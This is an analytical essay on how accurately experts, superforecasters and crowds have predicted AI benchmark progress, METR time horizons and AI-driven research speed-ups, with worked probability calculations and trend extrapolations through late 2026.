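Experts who know AI well can still underestimate it. The median LEAP expert forecast 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the four best existing models had together already solved three of the 15 problems, or 20%. As a reader pointed out, they had not all solved the same problem. Steinhardt had used a similar clue for MMLU in 2022.

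*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, claims that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. It cites Steinhardt and Cotra, who relied mostly on surveys, recollections and impressions of researchers. In the XPT, which scored forecasts from both groups, the experts were more accurate. Their knowledge could also help them more in 2022, when few people had used a capable language model, than in 2025.

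### Were the ranges too narrow?

Overconfident forecasters should see results fall outside their ranges on both sides, and the Metaculus tournament shows signs of this. When the crowd overestimated progress, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, four results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles for every one below the 10th. These overestimates were therefore large, while the benchmark misses were underestimates.

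LEAP gives a rough measure of the problem. Murphy and colleagues calculated that 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If forecasts follow bell curves, one expert's range is about 0.7 times as wide as the whole panel's. If the panel's combined distribution is also right, a 90% range from an expert in the middle of the group would contain the result only about 75% of the time, and a range from an expert far from the middle would contain it less often.

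Experts can disagree sharply on a single question. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. The problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, six of which were still open when the panel answered.

Wider ranges would have made the XPT's benchmark results much less surprising. Suppose the superforecasters' distributions were bell curves, and each had kept its median but doubled in width. The probability of a score at least as high as the actual one would have risen as follows.

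| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability | Probability with twice the width |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 25% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 23% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 34% |

Three results in the upper third of a forecaster's distributions would be unremarkable, especially when the same advances raised all three. But widening the distributions cannot bring the figures to 50%, because the medians would still be too low. Narrow ranges explain much of the size of the misses, but not their direction. Hypermind's three misses on MATH and MMLU were also all underestimates. If underestimates and overestimates were equally likely and independent, all three would be underestimates one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence.

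AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely, did not have this problem with benchmarks.

### How the choice of questions matters

Researchers write benchmarks that existing systems fail, so scores usually start low, with most of their possible rise still ahead. Forecasting organisers ask about a benchmark while scores are low enough to leave the outcome in doubt, and stop once AI systems have solved it. They don't drop questions about the number of published papers in this way. The best score so far on a benchmark can also rise but not fall. These differences could explain why the Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the other measures.

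A careful forecaster could have allowed for this, because it was clear that MATH was new, that scores were low and that AI systems had mastered earlier benchmarks quickly. If forecasters treated a new benchmark like a slow-moving quantity, they made a mistake, even though the organisers' choice of question made that mistake more damaging.

Forecasters can't, however, allow for which results people will later write about. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 benchmarks a 10% chance of a sudden jump, and two jump. An article about those two will report the 10% forecasts and leave out the 18 benchmarks that moved as expected. Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on robust image recognition in 2022, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified, but the underestimate on MATH is much better known.

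The XPT's record may have a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 38 resolved questions included "other AI progress indicators" besides the benchmarks, but its summary gives probabilities only for the three benchmarks and the Olympiad. If the forecasts for the other indicators were accurate or too high, the four results make both groups look worse than they were.

### One surprise or four?

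The simplest way to judge the four results together is to multiply the probabilities, as if each question were independent of the others:

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003, or 0.003%

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.002, or 0.2%

On this reading, the superforecasters gave what happened a one in 32,000 chance, while the experts gave it one in 500. This calculation makes the evidence against the superforecasters look overwhelming, but it exaggerates that evidence in two ways.

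One is that even good forecasts multiply to small numbers. If four results each landed exactly on a forecaster's median, the product would be only 6%. A fairer question is how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as the actual one. If the three benchmark figures are chances of a score at least as high as the result, the answer for three independent benchmarks is:

x(1 + L + L²/2), where x is the product of the three figures and L = −ln x

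This gives 4% for the superforecasters and 28% for the experts. If we add the Olympiad, and count it as 100% in cases where AI does not win gold, the figures fall to 0.3% and 7%. The superforecasters' figure is then about a hundred times as large as 0.003%, which makes it less damning.

The larger problem is that the questions were not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Suppose the overall pace of progress was the only uncertainty, and any pace fast enough for Olympiad gold was also fast enough for the three high scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. These figures are upper limits however the questions were related, because the chance of all four results cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one.

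The truth probably lies between these cases. If the superforecasters had learned that MMLU and the other two benchmarks would reach their actual scores, they would have raised their estimate for the Olympiad, but probably not to 100%. If they had raised it to 15%, their probability for all four results would have been at most 7.2% × 15%, or 1.1%.

The table shows how much this weakens the case by comparing each group with an imaginary rival who gave each of the four results a 50% chance. It reports how many times more probability the rival gave to what happened than the group did. It also shows how the results would change the belief of a reader who was initially 10% sure that the rival's forecasts were better.

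| Assumption | Group | Rival's advantage | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent results | Superforecasters | 2,000 times | 99.6% |
| Four independent results | Experts | 31 times | 78% |
| One shared surprise | Superforecasters | 22 times | 71% |
| One shared surprise | Experts | 6 times | 39% |

If the results count as one shared surprise, the reader still leans against the superforecasters but is no longer close to certain. The evidence against the experts should not convince the reader. The comparison also favours the rival because the rival's 50% forecasts come from hindsight. Among people who forecast in advance, Christiano gave about 8% to Olympiad gold by 2025 and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano's figure is only about 3.5 times the superforecasters', which is a weak reason to prefer his judgment.

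### An unlikely outcome, or a repeated error?

A defender of the superforecasters can point to the timing. They finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew money and researchers into language models on a scale that few people predicted. That one event could have lifted all four results. The XPT also covered many subjects. If a forecaster makes predictions in ten unrelated subjects, the chance of a 2.3% surprise in at least one of them is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%, and critics would then focus on that subject. Superforecasters matched the experts over all 38 resolved questions, as one would expect if they were competent but unlucky on AI.

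A shared cause can make several forecasts fail together, but the best reply to that explanation is that the misses continued. A calibrated forecaster takes earlier misses into account, so the next result should be about as likely to fall above the new median as below it, even if AI progress keeps speeding up.

The probabilities of misses in successive rounds of forecasts can therefore be multiplied, unlike those of misses in the same round. In 2022, the results on MATH and MMLU were both above the Hypermind forecasters' 90% ranges. For a calibrated crowd, each result had a 5% chance of being above its range, so the chance that both were was at most 5%. In 2023, when the forecasters had seen the first results, MMLU was above its range again and MATH was inside it. The chance of at least one such miss that year was at most 10%, so the chance of both years' misses was at most 5% × 10%, or one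 in 200. The crowd's actual beliefs may have been less wrong than this suggests, because Hypermind limited the width of distributions and some forecasts may have been left over from 2021.

LEAP's experts made their forecasts later and had the errors of 2022 to learn from, but their median forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still too low. Bad luck is a poor explanation for similar errors recurring over five years, although questions that resolve early are more likely to reveal underestimates.

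The reply is stronger against forecasters in general than against superforecasters, because Hypermind's contest was open to anyone and those LEAP forecasts were the experts' medians. All of the superforecasters' XPT misses on AI came from forecasts made before November 2022, so they count as one round. If the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is well above the superforecasters' LEAP median of 3.5 hours, that will be a clear second miss, made after they had the chance to learn from the first.

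## What reduces the error, and can the correction overshoot?

Forecasters who keep underestimating AI can raise their forecasts, and many had done so by spring 2026. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Silver's scale of technologies, and every group's average rose between the two.

### How far forecasters have moved

| Group | Average in wave 1 | Average in wave 8 | Change |
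|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74% ended within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. In the first wave, superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely level (38%). By the eighth wave, they most often picked "technology of the century" (43%).

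The higher of the superforecasters' two averages is more accurate only if AI's impact ends up above the midpoint between them, about 7.7. If AI reaches level 8 by 2040, their error shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11, but if it reaches only level 7, their error grows from 0.50 to 0.89. Nobody can check this before 2040, and even then people will have to judge which level AI has reached.

The short-run questions are a better test, and their results are less encouraging. Before the eighth survey closed, METR's result for Mythos Preview had nearly reached the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026.

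AI researchers have also revised their views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, cites a survey in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. But the review adds that rewording a question can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so researchers do not seem to hold these dates firmly.

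### Which trend continues?

One remedy is to rely less on judgment and extend the trend. For METR's time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially, the calculation is:

future horizon = latest horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time in days)

In January 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. (Cotra's 4 hours and 49 minutes was an earlier estimate for the same model.) The end of 2026 is about 402 days after the model's release, so the forecast now depends only on the doubling time.

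Forecasters can choose from several estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double. METR originally estimated seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cut its estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimates from METR's revised data that the doubling time is 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

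| Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 20 hours |
| 185 days | 24 hours |
| 135 days | 42 hours |
| 4 months | 52 hours |
| 3.5 months | 73 hours |
| 89 days | 122 hours |

The forecasts in all six rows assume that the trend continues, yet the highest is six times the lowest. Cotra's median of 24 hours is what growth at the 2024 pace would produce. Her 80th percentile, about 40 hours, is close to what the pace Greenblatt measured for 2025 would produce, so she gave only about a one in five chance that horizons would keep growing that fast.

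New data may not settle which doubling time to use. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. By then, the horizon would have reached 6.8 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 8.1 hours with a four-month one and 9.4 hours with an 89-day one. METR measured about 12 hours, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include all three predictions.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. When LEAP's survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling that every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the experts' median. If we start instead from Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes and count from its release in early April, the same doubling time gives 7.4 hours.

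A forecaster who believes progress has sped up must also decide when it did. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview, reports Anthropic's calculations with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. If the trend breaks at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it breaks at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the index. By that rule, horizons would grow about 54-fold in a year at the first rate and about 11,000-fold at the second. The second rate comes from a jump over two months, so it is a poor basis for a forecast a year ahead.

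### The record of extrapolation

The AI Futures Project's "best guess" in *AI Futures Model* (2025) is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods and call for systematic comparisons of influential models' predictions with outcomes.

In the cases that have resolved, extrapolating the trend has erred in both directions. On MATH in 2023, a straight-line extrapolation was far too high and Steinhardt's damped version was nearly right. On time horizons, even Cotra's forecast, set slightly above the long-run trend, soon looked much too low.

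Expecting a sharp break from the trend has failed too. Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might look like a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Developers scaled up training as those arguments assumed, but no very large jump followed. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario.

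### Combining forecasts and widening the range

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy in the XPT, but it cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares. It works best when some forecasters guess too high and others too low, as AI Digest's respondents did on FrontierMath.

Adding more forecasters can also make a group worse. In the latest Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI systems, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference well within chance, but a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below them (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). People may differ from AI systems here, though an organiser who wants only the best human forecasters would also have to judge them mostly on their records in subjects other than AI.

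Another remedy is to write down the no-change and trend forecasts before adjusting them. For LEAP's question about the 80% horizon at the end of 2026, the no-change forecast was 1.5 hours. The trend forecast was 3.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 6.4 hours with four months and 10.9 hours with 89 days. An expert who wrote these down would have noticed that a forecast of 3.4 hours assumed the slowest of the three trends, and would have needed a reason to assume it. Steinhardt worked in this order in 2022, with good results on MATH. The method doesn't help someone who chooses an answer first and then picks the trend that supports it.

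Forecasters can also assign probabilities to several trends. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a seven-month doubling time, 25% to four months and 15% to 89 days. Their median for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 is still 20 hours, but their 80th percentile is 52 hours and their 90th is 122. The median alone leaves out the fast scenarios, so the upper percentiles need as much attention.

A wide range has a cost, because it gives less probability to the values near the middle. The logarithmic rule that Prieto used for the Metaculus tournament makes it possible to calculate that cost. Suppose the results follow a bell curve, the forecaster has its centre right, and k is the width they state divided by the true width. The expected loss compared with a perfect forecast is:

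ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

The penalty is 0.32 for stating a range twice as wide as it should be and 0.81 for stating one half as wide. A forecaster who is unsure whether their range is too wide or too narrow should therefore choose the wider one. The formula doesn't help if the range is centred on the wrong value, as it was on the 2022 benchmarks.

### How a correction goes too far

The simplest correction is to scale up forecasters' next predictions by how much change they missed in the past. In the first two rounds on MATH and MMLU, Hypermind's forecasters expected on average about 42% of the actual rise. Multiplying every expected rise by 2.4 would have corrected that. The table applies the same factor to AI Digest's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

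| Measure | Original forecast | Scaled-up forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 111% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 100% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 110% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 62% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $16 billion | $31.8 billion | $30.4 billion |

The correction would have been too high on all five benchmarks, and above the maximum possible score on two of them. It would have been nearly right on revenue, which has no ceiling. AI Digest's respondents were a different group from Hypermind's and had already seen years of fast progress, so they were mostly not making the error that the old factor was meant to correct.

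Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues say that the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into AI training data. METR's task suite has similar limits. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time and four reliably. The suite therefore cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 122 hours.

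Cotra argues in the same essay that the measure itself may stop making sense. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If so, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size, and their measured horizon would rise sharply. She thinks dividing projects this way will only partly work, because somebody has to keep the whole project in mind. If she is right, even a forecaster who extrapolates from a fast trend could predict too little progress.

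Naam makes the opposite objection. He reports that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some gap is expected because METR times its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark estimates are still three to four times as long. A forecaster could therefore predict a benchmark correctly and still greatly overestimate what AI can do in a workplace.

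A fast trend can also slow when the inputs behind it do. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. Over the following year, horizons would then grow 3.3-fold, while a forecaster who had continued the 3.5-month trend would have predicted almost 11-fold growth.

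### The AI Futures Project's November update

The sharpest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. They had previously judged that AI progress was running behind their scenario, AI 2027. They say that METR's study of Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence.

The study compared Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the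 extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

They then estimated by several methods when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
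| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on Anthropic's data and all assume that recent trends will continue. In August, Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that gave similar dates, and said that they felt "somewhat more confident" as a result. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive forecast.

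Their employee reports are especially doubtful, and they acknowledge that such reports may be too optimistic. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier.

METR's main estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. With 1.4 in place of 1.9, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating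 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

A forecaster who gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 should not become certain of it because of one uncertain study. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it, the probability would rise to about 29%, and if they were 24 times as likely, it would rise to 50%. However, this calculation depends on the original 4% being reasonable, and the authors now think their model was wrong, which would justify a larger change.

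Other close observers had also expected less. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi thinks many people are belatedly correcting forecasts they should have changed months ago, but he worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

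Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Six months earlier, LEAP's median expert gave a roughly similar milestone only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, and LEAP's experts had not seen METR's study, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

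The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Someone who accepts a 50% forecast that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should put the overall probability at 35%. If developers do slow down and the milestone does not arrive, we won't learn whether the original forecast was too high.
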